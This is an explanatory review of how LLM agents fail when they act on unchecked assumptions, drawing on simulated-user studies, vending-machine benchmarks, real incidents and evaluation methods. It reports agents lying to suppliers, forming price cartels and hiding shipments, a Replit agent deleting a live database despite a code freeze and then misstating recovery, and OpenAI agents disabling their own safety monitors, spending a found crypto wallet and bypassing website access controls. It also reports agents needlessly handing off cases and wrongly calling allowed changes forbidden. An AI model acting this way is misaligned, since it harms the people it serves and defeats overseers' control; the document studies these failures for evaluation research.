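Repeating the test a few times can still miss a rare reply. If an awkward reply has a 2% chance of coming up in each conversation, it has only about a 15% chance of coming up at least once in eight conversations (1 − 0.98⁸).

Telling the model that plays the user to be difficult isn't enough either. Shim and colleagues compared their full simulator with one that only had the bad habits described in its prompt. When the simulated user was supposed to digress and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 87.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with the prompt-only simulator and 76.1% with the full one.

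Nakash and colleagues save the full state before each of the user's turns. After a conversation ends, a language model picks the turn where a different reply would most change what follows. It then writes three alternatives with the same purpose, and the conversation restarts from there with the one least like the original. With 12 conversations per task, replacing four complete runs with four of these branches raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 16.2. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81, so the branches mainly reduced the number of tokens needed to find each failure.

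Their checks also show that simulated users in general may cause some of the failures that researchers attribute to agents. On the airline tasks, a judge model found that the simulator's ordinary replies missed the customer's purpose 28% of the time, and the alternative replies did so 25% of the time.

### Predicting how someone will react

A supplier or a rival business differs from even the rudest customer in having something to gain when the agent does badly. The agent then has to consider how the other party will respond to each thing it might do. In principle, it should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

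Σᵣ P(*r* | *a*) × *V*(*a*, *r*),

where *r* is a possible response, P(*r* | *a*) is the chance of that response to the action, and *V*(*a*, *r*) is what the agent ends up with.

Suppose an agent can pay a new supplier $400 in advance for goods that it can resell for $600, or buy from a familiar supplier for a certain profit of $80. If the new supplier delivers with probability *p*, paying in advance earns 600*p* − 400 on average. The true probability is 0.7, so the advance payment is worth only $20 and the agent should stay with the familiar supplier. It could still pay the $400 for any of these reasons:

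- It doesn't consider the supplier's behavior at all, and just compares a profit of $200 with one of $80.
- It considers the supplier but thinks too well of him. At *p* = 0.95, paying in advance looks worth $170.
- It correctly puts *p* at 0.7 and pays anyway, because it miscalculates or loses track of its own estimate.

Only the first two are assumptions that the environment is cooperative, but the payment looks the same in all three cases. To tell the mistakes apart, an experimenter has to ask for the agent's estimate before it pays, or find one in its written reasoning. The customer study compares only final databases and error counts, so it can't show which mistake the agent made.

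### Suppliers who cheat

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine, and sets prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, scores the agent only on its final bank balance.

The company added several difficulties after running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to substitute a different product for the one they offered, and even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. An agent does well if it has a second supplier ready before the first one fails.

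In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average balance of $16,484, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The next table gives the balances of six other models and what Andon Labs and 新智元 reported about how each model treated the other parties.

| Model | Average balance | Dealings with others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
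| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when it had rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Suspected that its trading partners were fake |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

These are averages of about five or six runs, and individual runs vary widely, so the order of the last few models may be due to chance. The balance also depends on many skills. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work throughout the year and good purchase prices, which an agent can get by haggling or by finding a better supplier. An agent that saw through a dishonest supplier could finish with the same amount as one that happened not to email him. Running the same year with honest suppliers would show how much of the difference comes from handling the dishonest ones.

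Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but failed to get. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

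An agent that does this is taking the other party into account, since it correctly predicts that a supplier will charge less if he thinks he has competition. But it also tacitly assumes that the supplier won't check. The simulated supplier evidently didn't, though a real wholesaler may know what competitors charge for soda.

GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the models that lied, so lying isn't necessary for a high score. Honesty doesn't guarantee one, though, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that deceived others less than its predecessors and also earned less.

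### Expecting the worst

Fable 5.2 recognized that it was being tested and even recalled from the published paper how the simulation sets demand. It treated a supplier going out of business as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, which is nearly the opposite mistake to assuming a cooperative environment. 新智元 points out that it wasn't entirely wrong, because the benchmark's description does say that suppliers cheat and fail.

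It still finished twelfth. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly, paying about 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs attributes the result only partly to caution, because the model also had trouble keeping track of earlier events. But this is a fairly clear case of an agent that expected trouble and responded badly. Small orders limit what a dishonest supplier can take, but they don't stop an honest one from charging too much.

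The case also makes the scores harder to interpret. An agent that distrusts the test's suppliers because it has read about the test may still trust real ones.

### Rivals who break their word

Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and may email, trade with and pay each other. Each is scored on its own balance. In a July 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

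Each seller had an incentive to undercut the agreed price. If three sellers split the customers evenly at $2.15, each earns 65 cents per sale on a third of the sales. If every customer goes to the cheapest machine, a seller charging $2.14 earns 64 cents on every sale, almost three times as much in total, until the others respond. Anyone who expected the agreement to last had to assume that no seller would undercut the others.

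Did the other two assume it? Their acceptance doesn't prove it. Agreeing to a price floor costs little if one can abandon it the next day, so an agent that fully expected to be cheated might also have said yes. Opus 5 was no stranger to such deals, either, having proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. The broken promise didn't decide the outcome: the Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that is its score from playing alone.)

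Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* gives a better example of planning around a rival's future choices. Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with stock at wholesale, and its reasoning included "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." The plan depends on what the competitor will do once he relies on the deliveries, which is at least two moves ahead. This single excerpt shows that an agent can plan this way, but not how often agents do.

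In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, which was 27% less than it had made alone. Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, down 12%, and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930, down 25%. Sharing a location with two rivals would reduce any agent's sales, so these drops don't measure how well the agents predicted each other. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but an agent may refuse to collude because it thinks collusion is wrong, without having any opinion on whether its partners would cheat.

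### Whether the agent asks first

An agent can also plan as if it already had permission. It then makes the mistake of acting without asking, even though the other party may be friendly. None of these simulations isolates that mistake, although both kinds give agents many chances to make it.

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent's instructions say that the company that owns the business won't help and that only the final balance counts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and sold stock after promising to take it off sale. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. The suppliers hadn't agreed to any of this, but extra stock raises the balance even without its owner's consent. Because the agents concealed some of what they did, these cases look more like disregard for permission than a failure to realize they needed it.

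The booking tasks come closer to ordinary office work. In one of the study's sample conversations, an airline agent lists the flight, the number of bags and the credit card it will charge, and asks the customer to reply "yes" before it books. The score doesn't depend on this step, so an agent that charged the card without asking would still get full marks if it booked the right flight. Getting an answer is also unusually easy, because the simulator keeps the simulated customer in the conversation until he replies.

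A controlled test would need pairs of tasks that differ only in whether someone has given approval, with tools that work either way. For the team's review meeting, the booking tool would accept the room request in both versions, but the facilities desk would have approved it in only one. The researchers would count the bookings made without approval and the times the agent asked for approval it already had. Reports of agents exceeding their authority in real use can't be used for this comparison, because nobody knows what the same agent would have done with permission.

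The second count matters because agents sometimes turn to a person for poor reasons. τ-bench normally lets an agent hand a case to a human colleague. In an early trial of 240 conversations per condition, GPT-4.1 mini did so 17 times with cooperative customers, 58 times with customers who asked for unavailable services, and 87 times with impatient customers, even though a customer's impatience doesn't change what the agent is authorized to do. Shim and colleagues concluded that the agents were handing over too many cases and removed the option from their main experiment, along with the eight tasks for which it was the right answer. On those eight tasks, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 94% of attempts with cooperative customers and 72% with customers who also asked for unavailable services.

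## Failures of agents in real use

Agents in real use meet difficulties that nobody planned, unlike in the simulated shops and booking desks, where researchers chose the difficulties in advance. Their mistakes can lose people's files and money. Accounts of a few incidents are detailed enough to show what the agent assumed and which check would have caught the mistake.

### A folder that did not exist

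In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, describes how it began:

1. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
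2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent didn't notice.
3. It moved the files to the folder as if it existed.

According to the database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the moves overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed.

This outcome makes sense because move commands often treat the name of a missing destination folder as a new name for the file. Each move can appear to succeed, but the first file moved to "archive" becomes a file called "archive", the second replaces it, and so on until only the last file is left.

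The agent's plan implicitly assumed that the new folder existed. This assumption failed at the second step, before any harm was done, and a single command to list the folder's contents would have revealed the problem. Copying the files instead of moving them would also have kept the originals safe, even if the agent never detected the problem.

Other explanations fit this case poorly. The request was clear, and the agent wasn't ignoring a limit it knew about, since it had just proposed a sensible way around one. It may have misread an error message (a visible fault) or never received a clear one (a silent fault), but either way it didn't check the result. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from the user's own report.

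### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit runs an online platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted a database of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent queried the database, got empty results, and ran commands that destroyed the data. The data were live because the app used the same database for development and real use. The agent then said the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered them.

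The agent may have wrongly assumed that the empty results meant the database contained nothing of value. Counting the records another way would have corrected this. Or it may have wrongly assumed that it was working on a test copy, in which case it could have checked which database it was connected to. SaaStr's team admits to making the second mistake, because it had never occurred to them that the test and live databases were the same.

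But neither assumption would excuse the deletion, because the freeze applied whatever the database contained. The agent violated an explicit instruction, which is a different fault from overlooking an unstated condition. The people had also assumed that the agent would stop when told to. SaaStr later concluded that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent's own explanation doesn't establish the cause. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". The agent wrote this afterward, when Lemkin asked why the incident had happened, and a model can produce a plausible account of its behavior without any record of the cause. It had also just been wrong about whether he could recover the data.

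In that error, the agent instead underestimated how helpful its environment was. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack points out that the documentation described the restore function, so Lemkin could have looked it up. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for development and real use, and by restricting the agent to the development database by default. If the agent assumes that its mistakes can't damage real data, that assumption is now true by default, though the change doesn't make the agent more careful. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

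### A shop that quoted prices before checking them

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that an LLM agent ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

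An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, bought a large number, and sold them at a loss. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Claudius assumed its prices would cover the cost, which was already false when it quoted them. It had a web search tool and could have looked up the cost first.

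According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius had been "blurting out" low prices and over-optimistic delivery times. For the second phase, Anthropic required it to check both with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

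Anthropic considers these procedures among its most effective changes. However, it also switched to newer models, gave Claudius a better browser, and made the inventory system show what each item had cost, so the shop's recovery doesn't show how much the compulsory check contributed.

Anthropic's preferred explanation for many of the mistakes is that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to please customers. The discounts support this view, because Claudius can't have overlooked the problem with them. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

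Other mistakes in the second phase look more like hidden assumptions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent that acted as its manager were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Both agents had checked prices or suppliers, but neither had asked whether the deal was legal.

When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and withdrew the offer only after a colleague pointed this out. Many customers were trying to trick Claudius, so an ordinary office would probably have exposed fewer of these weaknesses.

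### Permission that nobody gave

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than was intended, including weakening the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tend to evade monitoring.

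Only the first explanation involves a mistake about permission. The agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them.

In two of OpenAI's other cases, the agents also questioned whether their actions were permitted or ethical, then decided for themselves. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test in which a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and used its funds to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model asked whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken it. In another case, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, although it had repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical.

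The agents wrote down the doubtful condition in these cases, so these aren't hidden assumptions in the sense used here. But the agents didn't ask anyone who could have told them whether the condition held. The wallet's owner had not abandoned the money just by failing to protect it, and the testers could have said that they hadn't provided the wallet.

Training may have encouraged such behavior. An automated grader marked some of the hospital-data model's responses as correct. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggested about an earlier incident at OpenAI that graders had rewarded successful cheating when they failed to notice it. A model trained that way might go ahead even when it detects that it lacks permission.

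Sometimes users let an agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has settings that control when it must get approval, and Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let it make more decisions on its own, partly to save time. If such an agent deletes something without asking, the user, rather than the agent, may have assumed that nothing would go wrong.

### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

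People report incidents because something bad happened. *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives the loss of the user's files as a reason for including the case. Another agent that failed to create a folder but had no files to move would have made the same mistake, and nobody would have reported it.

Nor does anyone count the runs that went well. Suppose that 80% of incidents involve an assumption that the agent didn't check. That sounds damning, but its meaning depends on how common such assumptions are in all runs. If *q* is their share among incidents and *h* is their share among all runs, then an unchecked assumption multiplies the risk of an incident by

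*q*(1 − *h*) / (*h*(1 − *q*)).

With *q* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.2, the risk is 16 times as high. If *h* is also 0.8, the formula gives 1, so runs with unchecked assumptions are no riskier than the others. Incident databases provide at best an estimate of *q*.

Incident databases probably also miss many silent faults, as bug reports do. Even OpenAI, which can read its agents' logs, took months to discover many of its 19 disclosed cases. Most of them happened in May or June 2026. OpenAI added four cases in October, all from June, and it had discovered three of those only in August or September.

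A log records what an agent did and wrote, but may not show what it assumed. The wallet case is unusually informative because the model wrote out its doubts. In the Gemini case, the assumption is inferred from the agent's next commands. That inference is strong, because an agent that believed the folder was missing would not move files to it, but the Replit agent's commands are consistent with several beliefs.

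### What went wrong in 142 failed runs

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the tasks beforehand and record the successes too. *Aegis* (Song, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs, totalling 3,656 turns, by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering airline bookings, a shop, a file system, customer records and medical records.

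They divided each task into small pieces of work and classified each run by the first piece that failed, which separates an original mistake from its consequences. They didn't count errors that the agent corrected on its own, so the results leave out false assumptions that an agent noticed in time.

They then changed the tools, but not the models, to make such failures less likely. The table shows how GPT-4.1 failed on 150 tasks before and after these changes, with counts totaled across the five benchmarks.

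| First thing that went wrong | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't find all the necessary information | Read only part of a patient's records | 13 | 2 |
| Lost track of its position | Changed files in the wrong folder | 3 | 1 |
| Misused what a tool returned | Miscalculated an average | 14 | 6 |
| Misapplied a rule | Changed a flight that the rules protect | 4 | 4 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | Wrote the wrong text in a file | 7 | 11 |
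| Ran out of turns or tokens | Made too many separate lookups | 12 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **53** | **32** |

(Some percentages in the paper's text disagree with these counts. For the shop tasks, for example, two separate categories add up to more than 100%.)

The first two rows correspond most closely to hidden assumptions. They account for 16 of the 53 failures (30%), though some of those agents may just have searched badly. The medical tasks provide the clearest examples. The tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and agents often carried on as if they had the full history. Agents in the fault-injection tests made the same mistake with partial data, but in the medical tasks the tool was working as designed.

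After Song and colleagues made the tool state how many records existed and how many the agent had received, GPT-4.1's failures to find the necessary medical information fell from ten to zero. This is better evidence than a log alone, because it suggests that the agents could fetch the remaining records but hadn't known there were any. The total number of medical failures fell from 11 to five. Four of those five runs ran out of turns or tokens, and the other broke a rule.

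A similar change would have helped Gupta. In the file-system tasks, when the agent moved to another folder, the improved tool confirmed the new location and listed its contents. A tool that did the same after creating a folder would have made the failure obvious.

Most of the other categories have different causes. When the researchers gave a model only the numbers it needed, it consistently got right the calculations it had got wrong during the task, which suggests that the rest of the conversation had distracted it. The rules and instructions were in the prompt, so breaking them doesn't reflect a hidden assumption either. Some agents made the opposite mistake and told customers that an allowed change was forbidden. Agents that ran out of turns may have assumed they had enough, but inefficient tools explain much of this failure.

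The improvements were partly tailored to the tasks Song and colleagues had studied. Across the three models, success rose by 11.8 percentage points on those tasks but by 7 points on tasks the researchers had set aside. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may fail in different proportions.

### Assumptions across 27 papers

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) looks for patterns in 27 papers that cover 19 benchmarks. It groups the more than sixty kinds of error named in those papers into six clusters. Each count below is the number of papers that focus mainly on that cluster, and some papers belong to more than one cluster or to none of these.

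| Cluster | Papers | Related hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in calling tools | 6 | A made-up value is close enough to the missing one |
| Planning and constraints | 5 | Usually none, since the task states the constraints |
| Decline over long tasks | 6 | Earlier steps worked |
| Coordination between agents | 2 | Other agents share the same information |
| Safety and security | 2 | An unclear instruction permits the action |
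| Flaws in the benchmarks | 4 | None on the agent's part |

The last column is an interpretation of the clusters and doesn't come from the paper. Albayaydh and colleagues sorted errors mainly by the stage of work at which they appear, so hidden assumptions have no cluster of their own. Inventing a missing order number and building on a failed command fall into different clusters, even though in both cases the agent relied on something it hadn't checked.

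The paper counts, six on tool errors and two on safety, also reflect what researchers have studied, not how often each failure happens. According to the synthesis, which is a narrative review, another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

In two studies, agents acted on assumptions they had not checked. In NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test with unclear requests, models tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. In ToolEmu, a 2023 test that used a language model to simulate tools for banking, health records and smart homes, even the safest agent made mistakes with potentially severe consequences in 23.9% of cases. It often made these mistakes by acting on an unwarranted assumption when the instructions were incomplete.

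The ToolEmu figure comes from an automatic evaluator, and human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it identified. If that share also held for the safest agent, its failure rate would be closer to 16%, not counting any failures the evaluator missed. The test designers also left out information on purpose, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests. The agents are also three years old.

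## How to measure the assumptions in a plan

Incident reports and failed benchmark runs reveal an assumption only after it has turned out to be false. They leave out the other conditions that the same plan relied on, and they can't show what the agent would have done if someone had warned it. An evaluator who wants to know both can proceed in four steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions before the agent carries it out.
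2. Mark how the plan treats each assumption, and weight it by its chance of failing and the cost if it does.
3. Run the task with one assumption true and again with it false, changing nothing else.
4. Repeat the false version with a warning that something may go wrong.

None of the studies described so far carries out all four steps, but researchers have tried most of the pieces separately.

### Listing what the plan takes for granted

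A program can extract the preconditions of every step in a plan if someone has written a full model of the world, as in *SIMMER*'s kitchen. Most plans have no such model, so someone has to work out the preconditions.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) measures the assumptions in computer programs written by LLMs. It defines an implicit assumption as one that the program acts on but the user's request doesn't state, where a different choice would also have satisfied the request but changed the program's behavior. For example, when asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code with four features that the request didn't specify. The code returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair, returns an empty list if there is none, and uses extra memory to save time.

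With Wu's prompt, a model receives the request and the finished code. It names every decision that the request didn't require, gives a realistic alternative for each, and then records each decision's category, description, reason and severity. In an early trial on 30 tasks, this prompt reached an F1 of 0.59. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a list is both accurate and complete.) Asking only for a list of assumptions reached 0.41. Asking what the model would have wanted to know before coding reached 0.37, because the questions were about what might matter rather than what the code did. It is therefore better to extract assumptions from a finished plan than from the request.

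Wu reports 676 assumptions in 180 programs, a mean of 3.8 each, with at least two in every program. GPT-4o compiled this reference list, and people checked it for only 30 of the programs, so the true number may be higher. Two open models working together reached an F1 of 0.82 against the list when an assumption only had to fall into the right category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when it had to match the specific decision. The models tended to miss assumptions that leave little trace in the code, such as a single line that keeps user accounts in memory, so that they are lost when the program stops. They also invented some, such as a rule that login tokens expire after an hour.

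An evaluator should pool lists from several models and have a person review the result. The agent should not see the list, because reading an item such as "the booking may stay pending" will change how it plans.

Many of Wu's assumptions are about what the user wants, so the user can settle them by answering a question. An office plan also depends on things the user can't settle, such as whether the facilities desk will approve a room. Military planners have worked on that second kind of assumption for longer.

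### Deciding which assumptions matter

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army at the end of the Cold War. Planners start from an existing plan and assess whether each of its assumptions is important and whether it is vulnerable. An assumption is *important* if they would have to change the plan significantly if it were false. It is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

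An assumption counts as important here only if the plan would have to change substantially if the assumption proved false. A concept for future Army doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. That mattered a great deal to the Army, but it could have carried on in much the same way without allies, so the assumption didn't count as important. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would have been in serious trouble if they weren't. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine they published as a sample, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important, which is a good reason to look beyond the assumptions that a plan states.

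To find the implicit assumptions, they took each thing the organization planned to do and asked what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. This works best when a planner could reasonably have chosen otherwise. For example, an army's decision to stress attack over defense depends on the enemy it expects, but no assumption about the enemy can be inferred from a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would plan the opposite. The same question works on an agent's plan for the team's review meeting. Canceling Thursday's meeting before sending the new invitations makes sense only if nobody will decline.

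The period the plan covers also matters. For the meeting, this period runs from the first look at the calendars to the meeting itself. Somebody else could take the room within ten minutes, but the company is unlikely to replace its calendar software within a week.

The rest of the method consists of precautions that an evaluator can also look for in an agent's plan. A *signpost* is an event that warns that an assumption may fail, such as a morning forecast of rain before an outdoor dinner, an example from Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning*. A *shaping action* tries to keep the assumption true, such as asking the team to update their calendars. A *hedging action* prepares for the assumption to fail, such as holding a second room. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing could prove in the short term that their method produces better plans. The only evidence they offered was that Army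 planners found it useful.

### Marking one plan

Suppose the agent's plan for the meeting reads: "Read the six calendars and compare the number of entries with the total. Assuming the calendars are up to date, choose a free hour. Book a room, and if the desk refuses, try the next one. Cancel Thursday's meeting and send the new invitations."

The evaluator marks an assumption as *stated* if the plan only mentions it, *checked* if the agent looks for evidence before relying on it, and *provided for* if the plan prevents the failure or says what to do about it. Any other assumption is *ignored* and counts as hidden. The weight in the table is the chance of failure times the minutes of people's time it would lose. All the figures are invented.

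| Assumption | Mark | Chance of failure | Loss (minutes) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar tool returns every entry | Checked | 5% | 60 | 3 |
| Everyone has recorded their appointments | Stated | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| The desk doesn't refuse the first room | Provided for | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| The desk doesn't leave the request pending | Ignored | 25% | 120 | 30 |
| All six people accept the new time | Ignored | 20% | 60 | 12 |
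| The building is open next week | Ignored | 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 |

The plan ignores three of the six assumptions, but those three make up 67% of the total weight (42.3 of 63.3). One of the three, the open building, adds almost nothing, so a plan shouldn't lose marks for leaving it out, though a plain count would treat it the same as the pending request.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the estimates behind them. If a second evaluator put the chance of a pending request at 10%, the ignored share would drop from 67% to 54%. The desk's records would give a better estimate of that chance than either evaluator's guess. For conditions with no records, the evaluator can report the share under a high and a low estimate.

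"Checked" needs a strict definition, because agents often look things up without testing anything. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides one. In one of its tests, an airline agent tries to change a reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. Looking at the reservation again would expose the error, but it counts as timely evidence only if the agent looks before it first uses the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight has changed. The evidence must also come from a source at least as authoritative as the false report, concern the same reservation and request, and be enough to contradict the report. It must be free of the injected fault too, so calling a faulty calendar tool a second time is not a check.

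For an agent that writes only its next step, the evaluator has to assign the marks afterward from the record of its calls.

### The same task with the assumption true and false

Since a mark of "ignored" describes only the plan, the next step is to make the assumption fail and see how the agent copes.

In Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), seven models each did the same tasks twice. In one run, the test software changed a single detail in the agent's first tool call after the model had written it. For example, a request for the weather in London went out as a request for Manchester. The agent could notice the mistake only by reading the result carefully. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

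Pairing removes differences in difficulty between tasks, because every task appears in both conditions, but it doesn't correct for runs that would fail anyway. More than half of the undisturbed runs were already wrong, and the swap couldn't make those fail a second time, so the rise of 22 points probably understates its effect on runs that would otherwise have succeeded. He and colleagues avoided this problem by giving an agent the faulty version of a task only after it had solved the normal one. As a result, their findings don't cover tasks the agent finds hard.

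A wrong final answer also doesn't show which mistake the agent made. He et al. analyzed 141 runs in which the airline tool falsely reported success. The agent relied on the report in 101 of them. In 57 of those 101, it never saw evidence against the report, and in 27 it saw such evidence only after using the report. Those 84 runs are clear cases of an unchecked assumption. In the other 17, the agent had already seen contrary evidence when it relied on the report, so it failed to use information it had, and more checking would not have fixed that.

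GPT-5.6 Luna checked the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked in any of its 30 runs and relied on the report every time. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since the tool's documentation said that "success" meant the change had gone through, and reading back every change takes time. The weights from the marking step help with this judgment because checking matters more for a flight than for a lunch order.

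One pair of runs per task isn't enough, because the same model can behave differently when it repeats a task. In repeated runs by He and colleagues, 11 of 89 model-task combinations varied in whether the model saw the evidence in time, saw it late or never saw it.

### Adding a warning

An agent may fail because it doesn't expect trouble, or because it expects trouble and can't deal with it. A warning helps only with the first. If *C* is the success rate with no fault, *U* the rate with a fault and no warning, and *W* the rate with a fault and a warning, then the fault costs *C* − *U*, and the share of that loss that the warning restores is

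(*W* − *U*) / (*C* − *U*).

Zhu and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ToolMaze supply all three numbers. For visible transient faults, such as a timeout that a retry would clear, the share is

(75.5 − 49) / (77 − 49) = 26.5 / 28 ≈ 95%.

For silent persistent faults, where a tool keeps returning bad data that looks normal, it is

(25.25 − 6) / (77 − 6) = 19.25 / 71 ≈ 27%.

So Claude could retry after a timeout and mostly needed a reminder to do it. With silent persistent faults, almost three quarters of the loss remained after the warning. The result was about the same for visible persistent faults, where the warning recovered 25% of the loss, but the reason was different. The error message already shows the agent the fault, but the agent lacks another route to the goal.

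The prompt also gave advice on recovery, so a bare sentence saying that tools sometimes fail would presumably restore less. These shares are therefore upper bounds on the effect of the warning alone, provided the rest of the prompt did no harm. With 400 tasks per condition, the standard error is about ten percentage points for the 95% and three for the 27%, if the runs are independent.

The ratio is unreliable when a fault barely lowers the success rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 1.75 points to visible transient faults and gained 3.25 from the warning, which gives a meaningless 186%. In such cases, reporting the three success rates without the ratio is better.

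A cleaner experiment would add the parts of the prompt one at a time, starting with a one-sentence warning that tools may fail, then advice on how to respond, and then the name of the actual fault. Two studies come close to doing parts of this.

Kaynar and colleagues added only an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% of runs when the system denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. The agents followed the instruction when they knew that something was missing, but they didn't know this when they had half a file that looked complete.

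In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman had agents prepare raw data with hidden problems, such as unconverted units or gaps in coverage. Some versions of each task included a hint that named a particular problem. A program scored the data separately from the caveats that the agent reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed seven of the ten tasks without a hint and 70% of the 23 versions with one, so the results show no overall gain, although Chen and Arifuzzaman describe one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited from a more general instruction to ask about hazards as part of its work. It reported 90% of the relevant caveats, up from 74%, so it could evidently already spot many of the problems it had failed to report.

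### When nothing goes wrong

A warning can also do harm on tasks without a fault, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test. An evaluator can easily test this by giving the warned agent the same tasks with every tool working, then counting the tasks it now fails, the calls it repeats, the needless questions it asks and the times it stops.

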